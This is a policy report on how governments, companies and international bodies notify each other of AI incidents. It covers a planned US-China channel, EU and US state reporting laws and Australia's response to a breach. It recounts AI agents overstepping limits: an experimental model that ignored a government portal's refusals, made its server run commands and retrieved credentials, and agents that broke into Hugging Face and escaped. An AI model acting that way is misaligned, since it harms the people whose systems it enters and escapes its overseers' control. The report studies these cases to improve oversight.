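Consensus protects both weak states that stand alone and powerful states that are outnumbered. In the autonomous weapons talks, it mainly protected powerful states. The equality argument also supports some objections better than others. A state that insists on taking part in a decision that will bind it is defending its equality with other states. But stopping the Red Cross or a university from speaking leaves that state's own vote and right to speak unchanged, and deprives smaller delegations of outside advice.

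## How do governments notify each other of an incident?

Governments warn each other about incidents through hotlines, embassies and directories of named officials, none of which was designed for AI. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to create a channel for AI incidents, but they have not published how it will work.

### What a channel consists of

Suppose an American company discovers one night that its AI agents have spent more than an hour inside the network of a power company in Chengdu. A useful first message from Washington to Beijing could be as short as this:

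> Agents built by a company in our country have had unauthorised access to a power company's network in Chengdu since 04:10 UTC. No government agency directed them. The developer revoked their credentials at 05:30, but copies may still be running elsewhere. We attach the addresses they used. We will write again at 08:00.

With this message, Chinese engineers could block the agents, and Chinese officials would have a reason not to treat the intrusion as an American attack. The message leaves out the model's name, the cause of the failure and compensation because these can wait.

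Somebody must have the authority to send an incident notification. If only a minister can authorise it, officials cannot send it until they have found and persuaded the minister. A duty officer would be faster, but the receiving government might wonder whether the officer spoke for the sending government. Governments could address this by authorising the duty officer in advance to send a fixed set of facts, and leaving explanations and apologies to more senior officials.

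The officer also needs a rule for which events call for a message. A rule based on effects ("agents from our country have entered a foreign network") is much easier to apply at night than one based on causes ("the intrusion was an accident"), because establishing the cause may take weeks.

How soon a deadline gets an incident reported depends on when the clock starts. In the Hugging Face case, the agents broke in on 11 July and OpenAI found evidence of their escape a week later. If a company in that position then took the full 15 days that California allows for incidents its law covers, officials would hear about the break-in after 22 days. According to Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, one existing line between the US and Chinese militaries, the Defense Telephone Link, needs 48 hours' notice to set up a call. Replacing it with an instant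 line would cut the total only from 24 days to 22, because most of the delay comes from slow detection and slow domestic reporting.

Sometimes the victim notices first but can't tell whose models are responsible, as in the Hugging Face case. Governments should therefore be able to use a channel to ask questions as well as send warnings. If the victim had been a Chinese company, Beijing could have asked Washington whether an American developer had lost control of its agents, and Washington could have asked the developers to check. OpenAI might then have found the escape a few days earlier.

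The receiving office should confirm at once that a person has read the message, without accepting the sender's account of events. Otherwise the sender can't tell whether the other side is refusing to respond or missed the call. Elmgren and Koh report that calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline went unanswered after the American bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after two military aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001.

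After the acknowledgement, the two sides need a schedule for updates and some understanding of what each will do. The sender might promise to shut down the agents and to correct any mistakes it finds in its first message. The receiver might promise to preserve the records investigators will need. Somebody should also declare the incident closed, or each government may keep treating the other's networks as a threat.

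The list of addresses in a message may expose how a developer runs its systems, and a reply may show which networks the receiving government monitors. Rivals can't enforce each other's promises not to exploit what they learn, so keeping messages short is a more reliable protection. But a short message is weak evidence that an incident was an accident, because a government that had ordered the attack in Chengdu could send the same five sentences. Detailed logs would be better evidence, but they are also what a developer would least want a foreign government to have.

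### The UN's directory of contacts

The UN's global directory of points of contact is the broadest arrangement for governments to notify each other of an incident. It covers cyber incidents, so it serves here as an analogy for AI incidents. States agreed on its design in 2023, and the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs opened it in May 2024. A government may nominate a diplomatic contact (usually in its foreign ministry), a technical contact (often in its national cyber response team), or both.

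The Chengdu message shows why it is useful to nominate both a technical contact and a diplomat. The technical contact could block the addresses within minutes but might have no authority to accept an assurance from Washington. The diplomat could pass that assurance to the leadership but might not understand what revoked credentials are. If a country has nominated only one of them, that person has to find the other before the country can act on all of the message.

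Enrolment is voluntary. More than 110 of the UN's 193 members had nominated contacts by early 2025. A message needs a contact at each end, so the coverage is thinner than this number suggests. With 110 states enrolled, the share of all pairs of states that could reach each other through the directory is

(110 × 109) / (193 × 192) ≈ 0.32

or about a third. The calculation treats every pair as equally important, which they aren't, since a few countries develop most of the advanced models. But it matters for the victims, who could be anywhere.

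The Office regularly sends a test message and asks contacts to reply. The response rate matters as much as enrolment. If one contact in five failed to answer, the chance that a randomly chosen state could reach another would fall from 32% to 26%. A reply shows only that the address works and that somebody reads the messages, not whether that person could find an engineer outside working hours.

The UN secretariat has also drafted an optional standard template for messages. A template helps officials remember what to include when they are working under pressure in a second language. A template written for ordinary computer intrusions would need additions for AI agents, because the receiver would want to know whether the agents are still acting without instructions, whether copies exist and who can switch them off.

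Joining the directory does not oblige a government to help. Under one of the UN's eleven voluntary norms of state behaviour, however, states should respond to appropriate requests to stop malicious activity that comes from their territory and targets another state's critical infrastructure. A power company in Chengdu would clearly count as critical infrastructure, but a platform for AI models might not. An official could also argue that an accident isn't "malicious".

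### How the United States and China agreed on a channel

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Both governments published accounts afterwards, but the talks produced no concrete agreement, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. More than two years then passed without another official meeting on AI. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) calls this gap remarkable given how fast the technology had developed.

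President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping revived the idea in Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman announced that they had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between the two governments (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Elmgren and Koh quote the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that talks would begin, probably within four to eight weeks, on a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors such as criminal groups. The texts that the two governments published in September do not mention this protocol.

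Bessent concentrated on an incident channel in meetings with Chinese officials the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. On 25 September, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. But late that night the White House published a fact sheet announcing the dialogue and the channel.

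The United States and China issued separate texts. The American wording below comes from the fact sheet as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), and the Chinese wording comes from the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
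| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Choice of term | Leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | Not mentioned |

Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. China has not adopted the term. Its foreign ministry said only that it "respects the phrase used by the US side", according to Global Times' *Chinese FM comments on US' use of 'superintelligence' instead of 'artificial intelligence'*.

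This disagreement probably does little harm for now, since both governments seem to mean the same technology. It could cause trouble once officials define which events require notification. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. If an American officer read "SI incident" that way, a leak of hospital records in Shanghai by an ordinary customer-service model would not count, though it would be an AI incident under the Chinese text. Officials could avoid the problem by listing the covered events and letting each government use its own term for the technology.

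The Chinese text also says the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. An incident involving a military AI system might therefore go through a different channel from one involving a company's agents. Neither government has explained which incidents would go through which channel.

### November 2026

Before the two presidents met again, Bessent said the countries were setting up a direct way for either government to quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). He also expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", as quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. China's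 public summary listed neither subject.

If EconoTimes has paraphrased Bessent accurately, he was describing warnings from the country whose models had caused the incident. Such warnings would fit the invented Chengdu case better than the first days after the Hugging Face attack. Bessent may have left out questions from the victim's side, and they would be easy to add.

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific economies. The following day Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed on human involvement in any major military operation that uses AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* does not report him mentioning the incident channel. The military understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of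 military SI*. In the Chinese account, reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for more communication to guard against AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control.

By the last week of November, neither government appeared to have announced a separate session of the dialogue or the opening of the channel. The presidents expect to meet again in Miami in December.

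Progress on trade was faster than on AI. The two countries' Board of Trade, which the leaders agreed on in May and put into operation in September, first met on 13 November, by video, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The AI dialogue dates from the same two summits. Trade officials had an easier job because they could start from lists of goods and tariffs, while AI officials still have to agree on what an incident is.

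### What remains unpublished

Neither government has published who will staff the channel, what threshold an incident must reach, what a message should contain, or what either side must do after an alert. The closest thing to a time limit is Bessent's remark, reported only in paraphrase, that either government should be able to warn the other swiftly.

The officials may have settled some of this in private. Secrecy would be reasonable for telephone numbers and encryption methods, but less so for the notification threshold, because the first information will usually come from a company. A developer that doesn't know which events its government has promised to pass on can't tell when it needs to contact officials urgently.

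Outside experts have suggested several thresholds for notification. Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Elmgren and Koh define an incident as a distinct event in which an AI system endangers life or property and an urgent, large-scale response is required.

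These thresholds give different answers when applied to real and invented cases. Imagine that each event below crossed the border between the two countries:

| Event | Triolo's trigger | Chan's trigger | Elmgren and Koh's definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents break into a platform for AI models, as at Hugging Face | Yes | Probably not | Probably not |
| An agent reaches non-public files on a health statistics portal, as in Australia | Yes | Probably not | No |
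| Agents accidentally shut down several hospitals | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Criminals steal an advanced model and spread copies of it | Not by itself | Not until it causes harm | Yes |

The example in the last row is from Elmgren and Koh. A stolen model might not have hurt anyone yet, so a channel limited to actual harm would not cover the theft.

Triolo's trigger would produce the most messages, which would help in an emergency because officials who exchange minor notices every month will know whom to call. But if agents routinely probe websites in both countries, officials could miss the important warning among dozens of trivial ones, each of which would embarrass the sender. Chan's trigger avoids this but might leave the line unused for years. Using a low threshold for routine written notices and a high one for urgent calls would probably work better than either alone.

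Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, told VOA that if an incident affected nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure, communication should quickly reach the two leaders. Governments should decide in advance how a duty officer would arrange that.

What happens after an alert is at least as uncertain as the threshold. LaRoche, a researcher, wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. A telephone line would let a government give that assurance, but it wouldn't give the other government a reason to believe it. Shutting the agents down while the other government watches the traffic stop would be more convincing than a verbal assurance.

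### The maritime precedent

In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, published by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Sarah Godek and Karson Elmgren use an older arrangement, the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, as a model for the dialogue. They argue that Washington and Beijing can sustain talks on shared risks when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see practical or strategic value in taking part.

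The two countries' defence ministries signed the maritime agreement in January 1998. Under it, officers meet each year to discuss how ships and aircraft can avoid dangerous encounters. They can also set up working groups and, if both sides agree, hold special meetings. A special meeting in September 2001 helped them review what had gone wrong in the Hainan collision that April. Because the agreement provides for consultation and not an emergency line, it did not help the American officials whose calls had gone unanswered in April.

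In December 2020 the Chinese delegation did not join a scheduled video meeting, and the American command in the Pacific accused China of failing to honour the agreement. The Chinese navy replied that the Americans had tried to impose an agenda China had not accepted. The two sides are supposed to agree on the agenda, so either can stop a meeting by withholding consent. The UN's Global Mechanism had the same problem when it spent almost four months without an agenda.

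The next interruption came in August 2022, when China cancelled the maritime meetings and other military talks in protest at a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives. The maritime meetings did not resume until April 2024, about 20 months later.

This record supports Godek and Elmgren's claim that such a dialogue can last. The maritime talks still exist after 28 years, despite a fatal collision, a boycott and a suspension. But regular meetings and a narrow scope did not keep them running in 2022. A gap of 20 months is a nuisance when officials are reviewing an old incident, but even 20 hours could be disastrous if AI agents are inside a power grid.

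The two governments could reduce this risk by separating urgent messages from the meetings and agreeing that the duty officers will keep answering even if one side cancels every scheduled session. They might not keep this promise in a crisis. China never formally suspended the Defense Telephone Link in 2022, according to Elmgren and Koh, but cancelling the talks around it made the link effectively unusable. With an explicit agreement, officials who stopped answering would at least have to break a promise, and the harm to their own country would be obvious.

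### The two IAPS designs

Governments would use Godek and Elmgren's proposed dialogue to agree on definitions of risks and incidents, share information routinely, set up notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. A coordinating group led by appointed representatives would oversee subgroups of technical officials, industry representatives and cybersecurity specialists, covering both military and civilian matters. The governments would introduce these arrangements in phases. They would use existing military communication lines for AI problems in the physical world, such as an autonomous ship or aircraft that behaves dangerously.

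Elmgren and Koh's earlier, provisional design is much smaller. They propose a voluntary channel for sharing technical facts, without enforceable commitments. They would place it in civilian agencies because political disputes tend to disrupt military contacts first. The 2022 suspension supports that choice. It is also a reason not to include military subgroups in Godek and Elmgren's single dialogue, unless the civilian part can continue without them.

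The State Department might lead for the United States, since it already runs the American end of a centre for nuclear notifications. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that has agreements to test the major developers' models before release, would supply the technical knowledge. In China, the foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration, the main AI regulator. Both pairs would combine diplomats with people who understand models, as the UN's directory tries to do. Elmgren and Koh also consider letting the Cyberspace Administration lead, so that a warning would reach technical staff without first going through the foreign ministry.

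The design excludes clearly adversarial incidents that someone has attributed to a state. This keeps accusations of spying off the line and makes it easier for both governments to join. But the exclusion is hard to apply when a warning is most useful, because nobody may know yet whether a state was involved. A Chinese officer who sees American AI agents in a power grid should be able to call because they might be part of an attack. The rule would work better if it applied only after the first exchange, once both sides had some evidence.

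A voluntary channel also depends on governments choosing to admit failures. They have the strongest reason to do so when the other side will notice the incident anyway and might mistake it for an attack. When the other side is unlikely to notice, a government may prefer to say nothing, especially about a weakness in its most advanced models. Governments would therefore probably warn each other about visible break-ins more reliably than about stolen models or near misses.

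Elmgren and Koh think that similar perceptions of risk would persuade both governments to take part. There are signs of this in China, whose 2025 national emergency plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. But competition discourages participation. Bessent said after Shenzhen that American developers had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. An official who believes that will hesitate to tell Beijing how an American model escaped.

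Neither design can make up for weak agencies at home. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies able to evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise action, the leaders' endorsement "produces a channel rather than a process". Triolo told VOA that both countries would first need to require major AI companies to report serious incidents. Elmgren and Koh would start on the channel before those systems mature, because it also takes time to set up. They are probably right, since officials can practise with harmless test messages in the meantime, although Washington can still pass on only what American companies have told it.

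## How do companies' reports reach governments and international bodies?

A company's incident report usually goes to the one public office named in a national or state law, and reaches other governments or an international body only if officials at that office pass it on. Where no law applies, the company decides whom to tell, when and how. The best-documented example is OpenAI's intrusion into an Australian government website, because the government presented almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it to parliament.

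### Three months to tell Australia

Services Australia, the agency that runs Australia's public health insurance scheme, Medicare, publishes statistics through an online portal used mostly by researchers. In June 2026 OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model, meant only for internal use, by giving it research questions. One question was about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). The model first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then turned to the Medicare portal, which refused some of its requests, and found a way to make the server run its commands.

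Most of the dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* and are in Australian time.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the United States) | The agent gets into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the intrusion, having reviewed old test runs because of the Hugging Face attack |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails a Services Australia address meant for security tips from the public |
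| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Staff find the email during a daily check of the inbox |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the weakness, rates the incident "low" in impact, informs the Australian Signals Directorate (the digital intelligence agency) and takes the portal offline |
| 19 September | The offices of the prime minister and several other ministers hear about it, as does Australia's AI Safety Institute |
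| 6 October | OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologises at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney |

OpenAI took 54 days to record the agent's access and another 29 to send the email. The Australian government then took nine days to inform the prime minister's office.

OpenAI had to decide in August whether to tell anyone, because Australia had no law requiring AI developers to report such events. Australia does require operators of certain critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents, as a minister pointed out in CNA's *AI accelerating cyber threats, making regional cooperation crucial*. But an operator can report only an attack it knows about, and Kwon agreed at the hearing that Services Australia might never have discovered this one without OpenAI's email. He said the company had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's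 *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. It was also trying to devise a standard for its own "voluntary actions", according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

The next gap was that OpenAI's staff had no designated government contact for AI incidents. They saw the matter as technical and wrote to technical counterparts, using an inbox open to anyone. Better access to politicians would not necessarily have helped. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the formal notice, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

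After Services Australia received the email, its officials had to work out which colleagues needed it. On 19 September someone in the responsible minister's office texted the agency's security chief to ask whether he had involved the AI Safety Institute, "as we will get asked when they were advised". He had not, because his team had concentrated on confirming and containing the problem, which was a sensible priority for a cybersecurity team. As a result, the government's specialists in AI models learned nine days late that a model had ignored a refusal.

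Officials also had no agreement with OpenAI about publication. On 18 September they read in the news that the company planned to publish other incidents within six or 12 business days, and wondered whether theirs would be included. The security chief said he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. According to HeadTopics, the Australian Federal Police later said they had not opened an investigation after the email because nobody had formally reported a crime.

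No rule required OpenAI or Australia to warn another government or an international body. By October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. Each organisation knew about its own case, but no public authority was responsible for compiling them.

The first email was also less complete than it seemed. In it, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, and Services Australia repeated this in a briefing for its minister on 18 September. According to IT-Online, a statement OpenAI published ten days later lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. Kwon told the hearing that the company had learned to inform people early, "even with partial information". Informing people early is right, provided the company also corrects the partial information and the correction reaches everyone who relied on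 it.

### Reporting duties in Europe, California and New York

The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties. Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or to run critical infrastructure. Article 55 applies to developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk". A voluntary code of practice explains how a developer can comply with Article 55. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the code, but Meta declined in 2025.

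California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover developers of the most advanced models. New York's legislators rewrote their act in 2026 to follow California's more closely.

| | EU, Article 73 | EU, Article 55 and the code | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Serious incident involving a high-risk system on the EU market | Serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | "Critical safety incident", in four categories | The same four categories |
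| Deadline | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 to 15 days, with 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Recipient | Authority in the member state where the incident happened, which informs the Commission | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent dangers, a suitable authority such as the police | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
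| Confidentiality | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information | The same | Exempt from public-records requests | Appears to follow California |
| Passing it abroad | Allowed, to countries with a confidentiality agreement | The same | The law names the federal government and state bodies, but no foreign government | Appears to follow California |
| Start | Depends on the postponed high-risk rules | August 2025; fines possible from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

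The EU amended the Act in July 2026. The amendments postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and, for AI built into regulated products, to 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 73 binds only providers of high-risk systems, so it will probably have little practical effect before December 2027. A company selling hiring software, for example, probably does not yet have a reporting duty under it. The amendments did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models, so a developer like OpenAI already has a reporting duty in the EU.

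If OpenAI's agent had broken into a similar statistics portal in Los Angeles, California's SB 53 would probably not have required a report. Nobody was hurt, and the agent got around the portal's restrictions, whereas the law's category for deceptive models concerns a developer's own controls. New York's law would probably not have required a report either, for the same reasons.

If the portal had been in Lyon, Article 73 would not have applied, because a model that looks up health statistics is not a high-risk system. Article 55 might have applied if the intrusion counted as a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI would then have had to report within five days of 12 August, by 17 August, which was 24 days before it wrote to Australia. But Australian officials rated the impact as low, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers models that a company has not released. OpenAI could have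 argued that it owed no report in any of these places.

Existing laws cover how companies report in much more detail than what officials do next. Within the EU, a national authority that receives an Article 73 report must inform the Commission immediately. Outside the EU, sharing is optional. If a developer told California about an incident at an Australian hospital, the state could send the report to the US federal government after considering the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. The federal government could then warn the Australian government. Neither step has a deadline, and either the state or the federal government could decide not to share the information.

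Some proposals would have companies contact a regulator before anything goes wrong. According to Biometric Update's summary of his November paper, Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University argues that releasing a sufficiently capable model changes the threat before any reportable incident happens. He proposes confidential notification, followed by a risk assessment, for models that combine serious hacking ability with foreseeable exposure. This would give officials some warning about a powerful new product, but a rule that takes effect at release would not have covered the Medicare case, because the model was experimental and OpenAI never meant to release it.

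### What if several systems are at fault?

The Commission published draft guidelines on Article 73 and consulted on them before the July amendments. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, January 2026) criticised the draft for assuming that one system causes an incident in a single event. Its examples of incidents involving several systems include pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market, which reacted to one another and pushed prices up without any explicit agreement, and the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading systems reacted to one another and wiped out nearly a trillion dollars of market value within minutes.

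Under Article 73, a provider must report once it has established a causal link between its system and an incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. If an incident involves two fuel retailers that use pricing systems from different providers, each provider might check its own product and find that it works as designed. Each could then honestly conclude that the other's system was the more likely cause, and neither would report.

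An incident can also consist of many small steps. Fernández Ashman and colleagues describe an attack that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a state-linked group divided its work into innocent-looking tasks and had Anthropic's model, Claude, carry them out. They argue that the draft would not clearly require this attack to be reported, because the harm came from the tasks combined rather than from any single one.

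The criticism is fair, although it applies more to the guidance than to the law. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes harm that a system causes indirectly, which could include cases where the system was only part of the cause. The Commission could say that a provider must report when its system probably contributed, even if another company's system contributed more. This would produce duplicate reports, but they would be useful because each provider has records of only its own system. An authority with both sets of records could see how the systems had reacted to each other.

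The problem is less serious when one company runs all the agents. OpenAI's agents posted thousands of messages to one another on the German site DseWiki, but the company had every agent's records and could have described the episode in one report. The guidelines matter most for incidents where agents from several developers interact, which should become more common as more companies deploy agents.

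### The OECD's common form

The 29 criteria in the OECD's common format cover the event, the harm, the people affected, the economic setting and the AI system. Some are mandatory, but only in the sense that a report without them is incomplete.

Much of a report on the Medicare case is easy to fill in from public information:

- Event: an AI agent gained unauthorised access to a government statistics portal.
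- Date: 18 June 2026 in the United States, 19 June in Australia. OpenAI had recorded it by 12 August.
- Countries: the affected agency is Australian and the developer is American.
- System: an experimental OpenAI model for internal use, without the full safeguards of the company's public products.
- Task: finding published statistics on medicine spending. Nobody told the agent to break in.
- Sector: public administration and health.
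- Harm: the agent read internal files and wrote new ones, and the agency took the portal offline. OpenAI found no evidence of access to patient records.
- Severity: low, in the Australian government's assessment.
- Response: the agency began repairing the portal's code, and OpenAI added real-time monitoring of its training runs.

The harm is the hardest part to classify. Harm to property is the closest category in the OECD's definition of an incident, since the agency lost the use of its portal and had to repair it. An official could argue that the agent damaged nothing and that the event was only a hazard. Even if two countries classified the event differently, anyone comparing their reports could see that they described the same facts.

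A shared format is most useful when different organizations hold different parts of the information. In September OpenAI knew what its agent had done, and Services Australia knew how its server worked and what the files contained. If each had filled in the same fields, an analyst could have matched the two reports by date and target and noticed any disagreement about credentials. The format would also help a third country compare the case with an intrusion into one of its own websites.

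A common form would have made no difference on 12 August, because OpenAI already had enough information to complete most of it. The company needed a rule requiring it to report, an address to send the report to and a deadline. A government can adopt all 29 criteria without supplying any of these. Countries need them as well as common criteria, because without common criteria they may be unable to compare their reports with those from abroad.

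### How companies share information with each other

AI developers also exchange information privately. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and one of its purposes is to give members a secure way to do this. It has no role in mandatory incident reporting. Members share three kinds of information:

- vulnerabilities, such as "jailbreaks" (inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards) or poisoned training data;
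- threats, such as the methods attackers use to steal or manipulate models;
- worrying capabilities, such as skill in hacking or in making biological weapons.

A developer that hears about another's failure can check for the same problem. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and told the Australian hearing it had found no unauthorised access to Australian government systems. The first news of that attack came from a public disclosure, but a private channel would be useful when a company isn't ready to publish, or when publishing would show attackers how to repeat an attack.

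Most of these categories cover general dangers to or from models. They do not include the name of a particular victim, and the victim is not a member. Sharing among companies can prevent future incidents, but it is a poor way to deal with one that has already happened to someone else. If OpenAI had described the Medicare intrusion to its competitors in August, every major developer could have searched its own records while Services Australia still knew nothing.

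Private sharing also leaves governments dependent on what members choose to tell them. The Forum's warning against accidentally triggering reporting duties matters little once an engineer has evidence that a model broke into a hospital's or a government's network. A clear rule could keep shared information about weaknesses confidential and still require the developer to report the break-in, whether or not it had told its competitors.

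### Liability and trade secrets

A company that reports an incident gives the authorities evidence against itself. Australia is considering one measure that could reduce the legal risk of reporting and another that could increase it. On 10 November 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review into the Medicare case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), one recommendation is to explore protections for developers and others who disclose incidents and near misses. Another is to consider a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by their models.

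The argument for tougher penalties is that fines do not deter these companies. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, said it is almost impossible to fine them enough and wants the people in charge to be criminally liable. The argument against is that an executive who might go to prison over an incident has a strong reason not to document it, let alone report it. OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion through a voluntary search of old records, which a lawyer worried about prosecution might have advised against.

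The two recommendations can work together if the law protects what a company reports without excusing its conduct. The review's model is Australia's "limited use" protection, which restricts how officials may use information that an organisation volunteers about a cyberattack. Regulators generally cannot use that information to punish the organisation, but they can still act on evidence they find elsewhere. Aviation regulators have long offered similar protection to people who report safety problems. It is harder to decide whether the protection should cover a company that reports late. OpenAI waited four weeks, and companies would have little reason to report sooner if the protection were the same regardless of delay.

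Trade secrets are a better reason to limit some reports than others. OpenAI told Services Australia by email that an outsider could send instructions to the server through the public reporting interface without a password. This described the agency's portal and revealed nothing valuable about the model. A full account of why the model behaved as it did could reveal training methods that competitors would like to copy. A company can therefore warn a victim quickly and keep its secrets for a confidential report to a regulator. Victims also have secrets to protect, and Services Australia had reasons not to want the weakness published before it had dealt with the portal.

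### Who should write the threshold?

OpenAI and Anthropic told the October hearing that they would welcome mandatory reporting. Kwon said it would set "clear expectations", and OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) offers to help the government develop practical approaches to identifying and disclosing such incidents. Companies already take part in such work elsewhere. In the EU, for example, independent experts drafted the code of practice, and the developers it was meant for commented on the drafts.

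AI companies have knowledge that legislators need to write reporting rules. In October, OpenAI was searching about 50 petabytes of data for misbehaving agents, at a cost of more than US$500,000 a day. Its engineers know which events such a search can find and how many false alarms it produces. If legislators set a reporting threshold without consulting them, the law might require reports of events nobody can detect, or a small regulator might receive more trivial reports than it can handle.

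But a company also benefits from a threshold that its own incidents would rarely reach, and it commits to very little by supporting mandatory reporting in general. A useful test of any proposed rule is whether it would have covered the Medicare case. A severity threshold probably would not have, given that Albanese himself called the privacy effects "minor". The rapid review instead suggests that the government consider time-bound reporting of "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents". This category describes what the system did and requires no minimum harm, so it would clearly include the Medicare intrusion.

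A rule based on behaviour would produce many more reports. OpenAI's notices to more than 100 organisations give a rough idea of the volume from one developer's review, and the company was still searching. Many reports would turn out to be unimportant, but they would still be worth having, because an agent that breaks into a statistics portal to answer a question about skin medicines could use the same method on a more sensitive system. A regulator could limit the burden by accepting a short form for minor cases.

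The law would also need to require companies to look for incidents. Every deadline in the EU and American laws above starts only when the company learns of the incident or its model's part in it, so a developer won't miss a deadline if it never reviews its records. OpenAI now monitors its training runs in real time, and Kwon said this had let it alert the New South Wales government to another intrusion within 48 hours. If the law required reporting but not monitoring, developers that search thoroughly would be at a disadvantage.

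In a letter to Albanese on 12 October, a parliamentary committee recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). These experts could notice incidents that a company had judged too small to report. Their usefulness would depend on whether they could see internal training runs, where the Medicare intrusion happened, and whether an American company would let them report what they saw to the Australian government.

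Australia has not yet chosen a threshold. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the accepted recommendations create no reporting duty and set no start date. The government plans to introduce a bill in 2027 and set up a regulator that can impose significant penalties. Albanese said that national AI standards, due by the end of 2026, would require a proper method of notification, but he did not say how quickly companies would have to use it. When reporters asked whether the Medicare incident would have broken the proposed laws, he did not answer directly.

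## How can people outside governments and companies report incidents?

Anyone can report an AI incident to the AI Incident Database. People can also publish research, complain to a regulator in some places or, if they work for the company involved, blow the whistle. None of these routes leads to an international body that has to reply. The OECD's monitor, which has far more entries than the AI Incident Database, doesn't yet accept reports from the public.

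### From submission to publication

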